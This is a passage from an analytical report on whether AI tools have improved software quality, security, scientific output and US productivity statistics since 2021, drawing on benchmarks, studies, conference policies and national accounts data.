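The paper discusses its limits at length. A Cursor settings file in a project shows that somebody tried the tool, but not how much the project used it. The effects were stronger in projects where Cursor's users wrote most of the code, which suggests that the averages understate the effect of heavy use. Comparison projects may have used other AI tools, which would also make the estimates too small. The median project had three contributors, and a company with compulsory review might have caught more of the quality problems. The tools studied dated from 2024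 and early 2025.

Agents also do maintenance. Much of it is migration, which means moving all of a team's code from an old library or language version to a new one, and teams put this off because it is long and dull. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the payments company Stripe reports that Fable 5 migrated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Mitic and Kelly-Fenton (2026), in *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*, describe Honk, an agent that Spotify built for the same kind of work across thousands of repositories. Anthropic chose the Stripe example for a product launch, and neither account gives the fault rate after migration. If these reports are typical, though, code complexity may matter less than it did, because complexity scores assume a human reader and agents will do some of the reading.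 He et al. concede that nobody knows whether such scores suit AI-written code. They also expect the added complexity to cause trouble when an agent fails on code that no person understands.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

A maintainer, the person who decides what enters a project, may reject a change that passes every test. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode around that decision. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote the tasks from their own repositories and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some of their criteria are blockers, which rule out faults such as wrong behaviour or changes to unrelated files. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. One that passes them all gets a weighted score that also covers criteria such as style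 and readability.

One task shows what maintainers object to. The task was to add a helper function that would print all the program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and printed the rest the old way. The result on screen was identical, but if somebody later changes where the helper sends its output, the program will split each of those warnings in two. Ordinary tests would not catch this, and many small choices like it add to maintenance costs.

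In June 2026 the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 per cent on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new version of the benchmark, released in October, with larger tasks and 43 per cent more blocking criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 led on it with 45.5 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent on the previous version. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

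Fable 5.2's score of 49.1 per cent implies that its patches met the maintainers' hard requirements on at least 49.1 per cent of tasks, from a short request and without correction. The share of tasks that meet those requirements must be at least as high as the score, because no patch can earn more than full marks. For example, a model that met them on 60 per cent of tasks and earned 80 per cent of the remaining credit on those would score 48. The score is therefore not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge.

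Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent at its Xhigh effort setting, which is impressive for work this difficult, but a reviewer still has to find out which patches are correct. Producing the patches costs little by comparison, averaging $6.72 a task at the High setting. The standard is also stricter than the one human contributors meet. In 80 per cent of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and its audits often found edge cases that the original change had missed, so many human contributions would presumably score zero.

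### Security

The public catalogue of security flaws, CVE, gained about 20,000 entries in 2021, 29,000 in 2023, 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025. The rise alone does not show a steep decline in software quality, because a flaw enters the catalogue when somebody reports it, which may be many years after somebody wrote it, and the recording rules changed during this period. In February 2024 the Linux kernel's developers began issuing their own CVE numbers, and they give one to almost any fix that might affect security, which added several thousand entries that year. At about the same time, the US agency that rates each flaw's severity fell behind, so counts of serious flaws alone also have gaps.

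AI raises these totals both by adding flaws and by finding them, but its contribution cannot be isolated. He, Miller and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found that AI assistants can produce insecure code, though controlled experiments gave conflicting results on whether developers write less secure code when they have one. Most of that research tested models that are now several generations old.

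The evidence on finding flaws is newer and much stronger. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest in which automated systems searched open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real ones. In early 2026 Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws in its Firefox browser that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and in April it fixed another 271 that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Professionals and volunteers had already been searching Firefox for flaws for more than twenty years. An agent checking Cognition's benchmark also happened to find a vulnerability in one of the projects from which Cognition had taken a task.

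These repairs are the best evidence in any of the four areas that AI has improved software people already use. A safer browser reaches hundreds of millions of people without their doing anything, while a new app may get only a handful of downloads. The repairs would also make the CVE series look worse, even though they make software safer. The protection depends on defenders finding flaws before attackers, who can search the same code with similar models. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 to vetted users for that reason.

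AI also makes more work for volunteers who maintain software. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a data-transfer tool built into billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because people were sending so many worthless AI-written reports. A few months earlier he had praised a researcher whose AI tools had found dozens of genuine bugs in curl. Unlike the people sending worthless reports, the researcher had checked the findings before submitting them.

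### What users notice

Users see crashes, slowness, missing features and adverts rather than these measures, and their ratings record these problems poorly. Developers choose when to ask for a rating, and Apple lets them reset an app's average when they release a new version. Most new apps never collect enough ratings to be judged by them.

People complained that software was getting worse long before AI coding tools became common. The computer scientist Niklaus Wirth wrote in 1995 that software was slowing down faster than hardware was speeding up. The programmer Nikita Prokopov made a similar case in *Software Disenchantment* in 2018, three years before Copilot. In 2022 the writer Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for platforms that treat their users worse once those users find it hard to leave. Anyone who blames AI for the state of software in 2026 has to separate its effect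 from a decline that people were already describing. CircleCI's success rates, which fell only after 2024, are nearly the only series here with a break at a time that fits an AI effect.

Doctorow's complaint also concerns a problem that better coding tools cannot fix. Filling an app with adverts is a business decision, and a coding agent will carry it out faster and with fewer bugs. An engineer could then measure an improvement in quality while users complain of a decline.

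Slow and unreliable software was already a known problem in 2021, and complaints about it go back much further, so AI did not start the decline. Agents have since made many repairs much less work, but outside security, users have seen little benefit so far.

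## Research output and research tools

Scientists are posting many more papers than in 2021, and AI accounts for part of the increase. arXiv, the site where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, received about 182,000 papers in 2021 and 186,000 in 2022. By late 2024 it was receiving about 24,000 a month, or nearly 290,000 a year. Growth had almost stopped before ChatGPT appeared and then picked up sharply, the reverse of what happened to Python packages.

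### What AI does to a scientist's output

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science). The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024, according to Labcompare's *AI Increases Number of Mediocre Scientific Papers*. The researchers trained a detector on AI-generated text and on text from before 2023, which people had presumably written unaided. They treated the date of each author's first flagged paper as the date the author adopted AI, and compared the author's output before and after.

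Output rose by more than 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and nearly 60 per cent on SSRN, according to Particle.news' *LLMs Boost Research Output but Undercut Acceptance Rates, Science Study Finds*. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions nearly doubled their submissions to bioRxiv and SSRN. This suggests AI helped most with writing in English, which had been an obstacle for many good scientists.

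The estimates could be too high. The detector has more chances to flag an author who posts five papers in a year than an author who posts only one, so the apparent date of adoption will tend to fall in a productive period. Some of the extra papers may also be old results that researchers hadn't had time to write up, and that backlog will run out. Anthropic's randomised trial of 400 social scientists, which has neither problem, found more projects started after six months but no more papers.

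Even at face value, the gain per author explains only a little of arXiv's growth. Liang et al. (2025) used shifts in word frequency to estimate AI's share of the text in 1.1 million papers. By September 2024 it was up to 22 per cent in computer science and up to 9 per cent in mathematics and the Nature journals. If a fifth of arXiv's authors had adopted AI and each posted 36 per cent more papers, monthly submissions would have risen by about 7 per cent, but they rose by about half. Much of the rest presumably comes from the growth of research about AI.

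Kusumegi and colleagues also found that, before ChatGPT, journals were more likely to accept preprints with more complex writing. Among AI-assisted preprints, complex writing was associated with a lower chance of acceptance. Editors could once treat polished, intricate prose as weak evidence of careful work, but AI has made that evidence useless or misleading.

In a second large study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. These differences do not show that AI tripled scientists' output, because those with more money, data and ambition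 were probably more likely to take it up.

Research that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than other research, and papers that cited the same work engaged with one another 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", and University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* attributes it to scientists converging on the same known problems. AI needs data, so researchers who use it move to questions with the most data.

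Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who wrote with AI cited newer and less famous work, which appears to conflict with the previous finding. Both results can hold, because a chatbot may help one author find an obscure paper while machine learning draws a whole field towards the same few datasets.

### Submissions nobody can explain

The extra papers go first to reviewers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of its last two editions, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, even after limiting each author to five. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, submissions rose by 50 per cent at SODA and 66 per cent at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and from 20,000 to 60,000 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. ICLR now limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have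 never published at a major AI conference.

The STOC committee is worried about more than junk papers. It writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such a paper could be correct and valuable, but its author would be unable to answer questions about it or say what to try next. The conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other in person, and they can learn little from a speaker who doesn't understand the result.

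The committee also expects more mediocre papers. Theorists used to screen their own work because they knew STOC's high standard and a weak submission wasted months of effort. Newcomers who can generate a paper in a day know less about the standard and lose less if a paper is rejected. The same reasoning applies to app stores.

Under STOC's new rules, submissions are public and carry the authors' names. The *Author Video Instructions* require a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the result, and they allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors may use AI for the research and the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers may also use AI. The committee calls the rules an experiment.

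The doubling is good evidence of higher volume but provides almost no evidence yet about quality. Authors will hear the decisions on 1 February 2027, and even those will be hard to interpret because a conference has limited places for talks.

### The proofs of late 2026

Mathematics is the clearest counterexample to the claim that the ambition of AI's work has plateaued. In 2021 the best language models solved fewer than one in ten problems on a standard test taken from school mathematics competitions. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a problem about how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

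The same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published faster algorithms for two problems: 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Theorists had long assumed that nobody could substantially beat the known running times, which grow with the square and the cube of the input's size, respectively, and had built many other results on that assumption. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof that the assumption was wrong, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

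On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given point. The hypothesis tightly limits how far the true count can differ from the estimate. Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

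He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from definitions and earlier results. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). No readable version exists. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have very little idea why. This is an extreme case of what worries the STOC committee, although Alpöge, unlike the authors the committee has in mind, knows the subject well.

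Progress of this kind may not carry over to other fields, because success in mathematics is unusually easy to check. Suppose a model finds a correct answer once in a thousand attempts. If a computer can check each attempt, the model can run unattended until one passes. If each check takes a week in a laboratory, a thousand attempts take one team 19 years. Most of science is closer to the second case, and in much of social science even a careful experiment doesn't give a conclusive answer. Software is somewhere in between, since a maintainer may reject a program that passes every test.

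Mathematics without a formal check has the same problem. OpenAI released a large batch of results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others that day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Proof checkers are designed to catch such errors, so the three manuscripts presumably had no complete formal version.

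A hard problem solved is also not the same as a useful product. The new running time for 3SUM grows as the input size to the power of 1.9992 instead of 2. For a list of a million numbers, that is a saving of

1,000,000^0.0008 ≈ 1.011,

or about 1 per cent, even if the new method has no extra overhead, which it surely has. No program will run noticeably faster. The result matters because it overturns what theorists believed, and anyone who wants to see it in a measure of returns will be disappointed.

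### Agents inside the AI laboratories

Research tools should show their largest gains at AI companies, because staff there get the newest models first and can measure much of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finished tasks given to them by the company's researchers without further help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

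Doubling the success rate can more than double the time saved, because the researcher has to check every attempt, including the failures. Suppose agents attempt 100 three-hour tasks, and each attempt takes half an hour to check. If 23 succeed, the researcher saves 69 hours of work and spends 50 checking, for a net gain of 19 hours. If 46 succeed, the researcher saves 138 hours and the net gain is 88, more than four times as much. If each check had taken 45 minutes, checking would have taken more time than the March agents, with their 23 successes, saved.

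OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could bias the rate in either direction. People who learn what agents are good at will hand over more suitable tasks and raise the rate, while people who come to trust agents will hand over harder ones and lower it. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, according to the same report, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, and the company expects overall progress to be slower than such counts suggest.

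In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each day a researcher worked. These figures measure activity rather than research output. The Rundown AI reports that interviewees complained to OpenAI of "AI slop" and of agents' poor judgment about research.

A survey question in the November report comes closer to measuring value. The median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If 60 people with agents produce at least as much value as 100 without, each produces at least 1.67 times as much. That falls within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR's survey of technical workers found, although both figures rest on people's guesses about a hypothetical trade.

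### From eight times the code to two and a half times the research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, the METR researcher, asked how much more research per person that implies. The increase must be less than eightfold, because code is only one input to research, alongside thinking, writing and talking to colleagues.

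His simplest model assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that a line of code is worth what it used to be, and that AI helps with nothing else. It combines the inputs as

research = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, research output rises to 2.83 times its original level, the square root of eight. This calculation uses an elasticity of substitution of one between coding and other work. Kwa then varied the elasticity and let researchers move their time to wherever it was worth most.

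| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If the two are hard to substitute, people shift hours from coding to other work, so producing eight times the code takes an enormous speedup. If they are easy to substitute, people code nearly all day and a smaller speedup is enough. The column is stable partly by coincidence, because the effect of the elasticity cancels when code output rises by about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

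Kwa thinks the real gain is lower, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for that gives a gain of 2.33 to 2.66 times. If AI's code is also as wordy as it was in METR's early trial, eight times as many lines contain only about 4.4 times as much substance, and the range falls to 1.84 to 2.08 times. He thinks verbosity can't explain the whole increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code. His central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times.

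Kwa says that others at METR disagree with both his assumptions and his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His weakest assumption is that researchers divide their time sensibly. He lists things his colleagues have built with AI that they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and concedes that people may write code because it has become fun. If much of the eightfold rise consists of such work, the gain in research could be well under twofold.

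Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between the stages of software production, but in Kwa's model a figure that low would mean that coding had become more than 114 times as fast per hour, which is implausible. Either research work is much easier to rearrange than the path from code to release, or a large share of Anthropic's new lines of code has very little value. Line counts alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

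METR has made an estimate that avoids this problem by starting from the finished product. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

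Kwa's figure of 2.5 times per researcher can be converted into a speedup in AI progress. Progress also depends on computing power, and he cites a rule of thumb that it is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55. The gain per researcher then speeds up progress by 2.5^0.55, or about 1.66 times. The match with 1.7 is encouraging, but both numbers are uncertain enough that it could easily be a coincidence. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other analyses of METR's benchmark data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

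Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's unpublished report gave a central estimate of slightly under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, so they share some of the advantage that mathematics has.

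Still, this is the best evidence in research or software that a gain in code has reached a final product. It comes from a company whose product is the AI itself, with the money to run agents all day and thousands of automated tests to check whether a change worked.

### Drug trials and the wait for returns

Many people expect research tools to bring the greatest benefits in medicine, but drug companies have to wait far longer to sell a new product than AI companies, which can sell a better model within weeks of finishing it. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Requarth borrows a comparison with a motorway, where extra lanes do nothing for traffic queuing at a tollbooth. Clinical trials hold up drug development in the same way.

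Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, is the furthest advanced of the drugs found with generative AI. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, had chosen the molecule by early 2021, after about 18 months of work. The drug then went through safety tests in healthy volunteers and a twelve-week trial in 71 patients. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in patients on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The first patient in the final, Phase 3 trial received a dose on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four more years if all goes well, so the drug would reach the market around 2030, about nine years after Insilico chose the molecule.

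AI can't speed up most of the trial and approval stage, because researchers have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether they get better. If finding a drug normally takes four years, and trials and approval take eight, cutting the first stage to a year and a half would shorten the whole process by about a fifth, from 12 years to 9.5.

Choosing better molecules could matter more than choosing them faster, because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A company that tests 20 drugs gets about two approvals. If AI raised the success rate to 20 per cent, the company would get about four approvals from the same number of trials. If AI only supplied more candidates of the same quality, the company would have to pay for twice as many trials to get four. Too few AI-designed drugs have reached Phase 3 to show whether they succeed more often.

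A drug whose design began with the tools of 2021 could hardly be on sale by December 2026, however good the tools were. The lack of approved AI drugs is therefore not evidence for or against the plateau claim, and the first results that could test it are due around the end of the decade.

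## Productivity and software investment in national statistics

AI-written software can affect in three ways the output and productivity figures that governments publish every quarter. If software companies produce more with the same staff, the measured output of their industry rises. If businesses acquire more software, investment rises, because national accounts treat a program that a firm will use for more than a year as an asset, like a lorry, and count it in gross domestic product (GDP). If a shop or a hospital works faster because of a better program, its output per hour rises, but the statistics don't attribute the gain to software.

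Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity excludes the contributions of extra capital and a more skilled workforce, so it is closer to what people mean by efficiency. A firm that buys every worker a faster computer will probably raise its labour productivity, but its total factor productivity rises only if output grows by more than the new computers would normally add.

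### Valuing software that nobody sells

National accounts value packaged software at what buyers pay for it. A program that a bank writes for its own staff has no price, so statisticians value it at what it cost to make. In the United States, they estimate that cost mainly from the number of programmers, their pay and the share of their time spent on new software, then add an allowance for other expenses.

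Suppose a bank needs a program that flags suspicious payments. Its programmers take 1,000 hours to write it, at 100 dollars an hour. With AI, they need 500 hours and 5,000 dollars of AI use.

| | Without AI | With AI, one program | With AI, two programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers' hours | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Pay | $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| AI bill | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Investment in the accounts | $100,000 | $55,000 | $110,000 |
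| Recorded output per hour | $100 | $110 | $110 |
| Programs per 1,000 hours | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the bank builds only one program, the accounts record 45 per cent less investment even though it gets the software it wanted. Adjusting for inflation does not correct this, because the price index for own-account software mostly follows programmers' pay, which has not changed. If the bank keeps its programmers busy and builds two programs, the accounts record only 10 per cent more investment, all of it from the AI bill. If the allowance for other expenses leaves out that bill, the accounts record no increase.

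Some of the missing gain can appear later. If the program lets the bank handle more payments with the same staff, the bank's output per hour rises. Because the accounts have recorded too little software capital, they count the improvement as total factor productivity growth in banking.

Own-account software accounted for about 100 billion dollars of US investment in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) shows that it added 0.1 percentage points to the growth of the country's capital in every year from 2019 to 2024. Because the price index for this software relies on costs, the figure would be the same whether programmers' in-house output had stayed flat or grown a great deal in the same number of hours. If the true value of own-account software were double the recorded one, the missing 100 billion dollars would be only about 0.3 per cent of GDP. Software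 that contractors write to order, roughly 37 per cent of software investment, has a similar problem, because no two jobs are alike and its price index also relies on costs.

### Prices and free software

A different difficulty with packaged software is judging how much of a price change reflects a better product. Statisticians have to do this because they divide the change in spending by the change in prices to find out how much more software firms bought. The official price index is in *Gross Private Domestic Investment* and spending in current dollars is in *Private fixed investment*, both from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. The growth rates below are annualised.

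| Quarter | Spending on software | Price index | Real investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | +9.2% | −8.1% | +18.8% |
| April to June 2025 | +11.4% | −12.0% | +26.6% |
| July to September 2025 | +10.9% | +7.1% | +3.6% |
| October to December 2025 | +8.7% | +3.7% | +4.8% |
| January to March 2026 | About +8% | −11.7% | +21.9% |

Firms' software spending grew by 8 to 11 per cent in every quarter, while real investment appeared to surge, stall and surge again. Nearly all of the variation in real investment comes from the price index. Software vendors may have cut their prices sharply and then raised them, but a reported 22 per cent surge in software investment would mostly reflect a change in measured prices.

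Errors in software price indexes can make measured real output too low or too high. It is too low when vendors improve their products without raising prices and the index misses the improvement. It is too high when vendors add an AI feature that few customers want, raise the price, and the increase is counted as payment for quality.

Free software adds little to GDP, because GDP counts what people pay. A free app without adverts adds nothing, and neither do the security fixes that Mozilla made to Firefox with AI's help. Replacing a paid product can even reduce GDP. If a team replaces a $10,800 subscription with a home-made tool that costs $6,000, it does the same work as before, but the national accounts record $4,800 less spending.

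### The US figures since 2021

Figures for annual labour productivity growth come from FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, which covers most of the private economy outside farming. FRED also provides total factor productivity in *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, labour productivity for software publishers in *Labor Productivity for Information*, and software investment in *Real gross domestic product*. The latest labour productivity figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December.

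| Growth on the year before | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.1% | −1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% (July to September) |
| Total factor productivity | 3.9% | −1.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% | Annual only |
| Labour productivity, software publishers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 12.9% | Annual only |
| Real software investment | 14.9% | 14.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 11.1% | 13.8% (January to March) |

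Estimates of recent productivity growth depend heavily on the starting year. Labour productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. From 2021 to 2025, however, it grew by only 1.4 per cent a year, because the fall in 2022 cancelled much of the later growth. Total factor productivity grew by about 0.7 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, close to its rate of 0.6 per cent from 2007 to 2019. The year 2021 is an awkward baseline because the pandemic had removed many low-paid jobs, which raised average output per hour. But the plateau claim uses that baseline, and on these figures the claim holds for the national economy up to 2025.

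Labour productivity grew much faster in the newest quarter, July to September 2026. The annualised rate was 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020, with output up 4.9 per cent and hours unchanged. The first estimate, a month earlier, had been 3.6 per cent. One quarter is weak evidence in either direction. *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, a review from the Productivity Institute, a British research body, shows that the Bureau had also announced 4.9 per cent for the same quarter of 2025. Later revisions must have lowered that figure, or the new one would not be the highest since 2020. Growth over the whole year was 2.4 per cent, close to the rates of 2023 to 2025.

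Software publishers, which sell packaged programs, had the largest productivity gain of the 30 service industries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). Their output rose by 12.1 per cent in 2025 while their hours fell by 0.7 per cent. Output per hour at wired telecoms companies, also in the information sector, fell by 10.8 per cent. The software figure is the best sign in the official data that AI tools have made the industry more productive. But software publishers' gains have averaged 9.7 per cent a year since 1987, so 2025 was a good year for them, though not an extraordinary one. Growth was unusually slow from 2021 to 2024, averaging under 4 per cent a year. Sales of AI products would also raise the industry's output, whether or not AI wrote its code.

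Revisions to this series are large. Before the August 2026 update, FRED's *Labor Productivity for Information* implied that software publishers' productivity rose by a total of 5 per cent between 2021 and 2024; after it, the gain was about 12 per cent. FRED's *Hours Worked for Information* shows that their hours rose by a fifth from 2021 to 2023, then fell by 1 per cent over the next two years. Firms had hired heavily and then stopped, which would raise output per hour as new staff settled in, even without AI.

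Real software investment grew by 66 per cent between the first quarters of 2021 and 2026, compared with 72 per cent over the previous five years, according to quarterly data in FRED's *Real gross domestic product*. Businesses therefore added software no faster in the years of AI coding tools than just before them. Growth slowed to 5 per cent a year in the two years after ChatGPT's release, then rose to nearly 15 per cent a year from the end of 2024. New iOS apps and Python packages also went through a weak period and then recovered. However, the price index accounts for part of the acceleration in investment, and some of the new spending must be on AI services themselves. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports a first estimate of 9.6 per cent annualised growth in software investment for July to September 2026.

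Workers have received a smaller share of the productivity gains across the business economy than at software publishers. In the business economy, hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent after inflation in the year to September 2026, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7 per cent. At software publishers in 2025, hourly pay rose by 11.9 per cent, almost as much as productivity, so the labour cost of each unit of output fell by less than 1 per cent.

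### Europe

Productivity has grown much more slowly in Europe than in the United States, although both have had access to the same AI tools. The European Central Bank calculated in 2024 that output per hour in the euro area had risen by about 1 per cent since the end of 2019, compared with nearly 7 per cent in the United States. In November 2025 Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official forecasts, cut its estimate of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year.

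Differences in AI use do not explain much of this gap, most of which opened before coding agents existed. Daniotti and colleagues estimated in their preprint that AI was writing 24 per cent of new Python functions in Germany and 23 per cent in France at the end of 2024, compared with 30 per cent in the United States. If AI had the same effect on output everywhere, the six-point difference between Germany and the United States would mean about 0.5 per cent fewer commits in Germany. Energy prices and the reluctance of European firms to lay people off in 2022 and 2023 are more likely causes.

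### Hulten's rule

How large a rise in national productivity should better software produce? The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, for small changes in a competitive economy,

growth in national total factor productivity = Σ (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × industry's productivity growth,

with the sum running over all industries. If an industry has sales worth 3 per cent of GDP and learns to make the same output with 10 per cent fewer resources, it frees resources worth 0.3 per cent of GDP for other uses.

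US businesses were investing in software at an annual rate of 782 billion dollars at the end of 2025. RSM's *American economy is a resilient beast even as job creation slows* puts the size of the economy at about 30 trillion dollars, so software's share is 2.6 per cent. Interactive agents raised releases by somewhere between 8 and 20 per cent among adopters on GitHub. If every software producer had become more efficient by that much, the national gain would be

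0.026 × 8% = 0.2% to 0.026 × 20% = 0.5%.

Spread over two years, that is 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points a year, similar in size to ordinary revisions to annual productivity figures. The share is approximate because investment excludes software that consumers buy and some that firms treat as a running cost.

Labour productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle. By the same rule, software production alone could account for this only if it became about 31 per cent more efficient every year. None of the studies of firms or developers found a gain close to that in finished software. If AI has raised national productivity noticeably, most of the gain must have come from AI in other kinds of work, or from better software making its users more efficient.

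Daniotti and colleagues used similar reasoning for their dollar estimates, and their preprint also applied the larger gains found in other studies to US employers' spending on coding.

| Assumed gain in coding | Spending on coding | Value a year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (their own estimate, preprint) | $400–600 billion | $9.6–14.4 billion | 0.03–0.05% |
| 3.6% (their own estimate, *Science*) | $637–1,063 billion | $23–38 billion | 0.08–0.13% |
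| 8.2% (average of studies of commits and pull requests) | $400–600 billion | $33–49 billion | 0.11–0.16% |
| 16% (average of trials of completion time) | $400–600 billion | $64–96 billion | 0.21–0.32% |

The best-known estimate, 9.6 to 14.4 billion dollars, would be too small to see in national data. In August 2026 the Bureau revised productivity growth for 2025 from 2.2 to 2.3 per cent, according to FRED, and that tenth of a point amounts to more than 20 billion dollars. Daniotti and colleagues note that a larger supply of code could lower its value, which would make all four estimates too high.

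Hulten's rule is a poor guide to the effects of large productivity gains, because industries' shares of the economy change. American farming became far more productive over the twentieth century, but people did not want that much more food, and farming shrank to about 1 per cent of the economy. Further gains on farms now hardly affect total productivity. If demand for cheaper software is similarly limited, software's share will fall and each new gain will count for less, but its share will grow if firms keep finding uses for it.

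### Acemoglu's forecast

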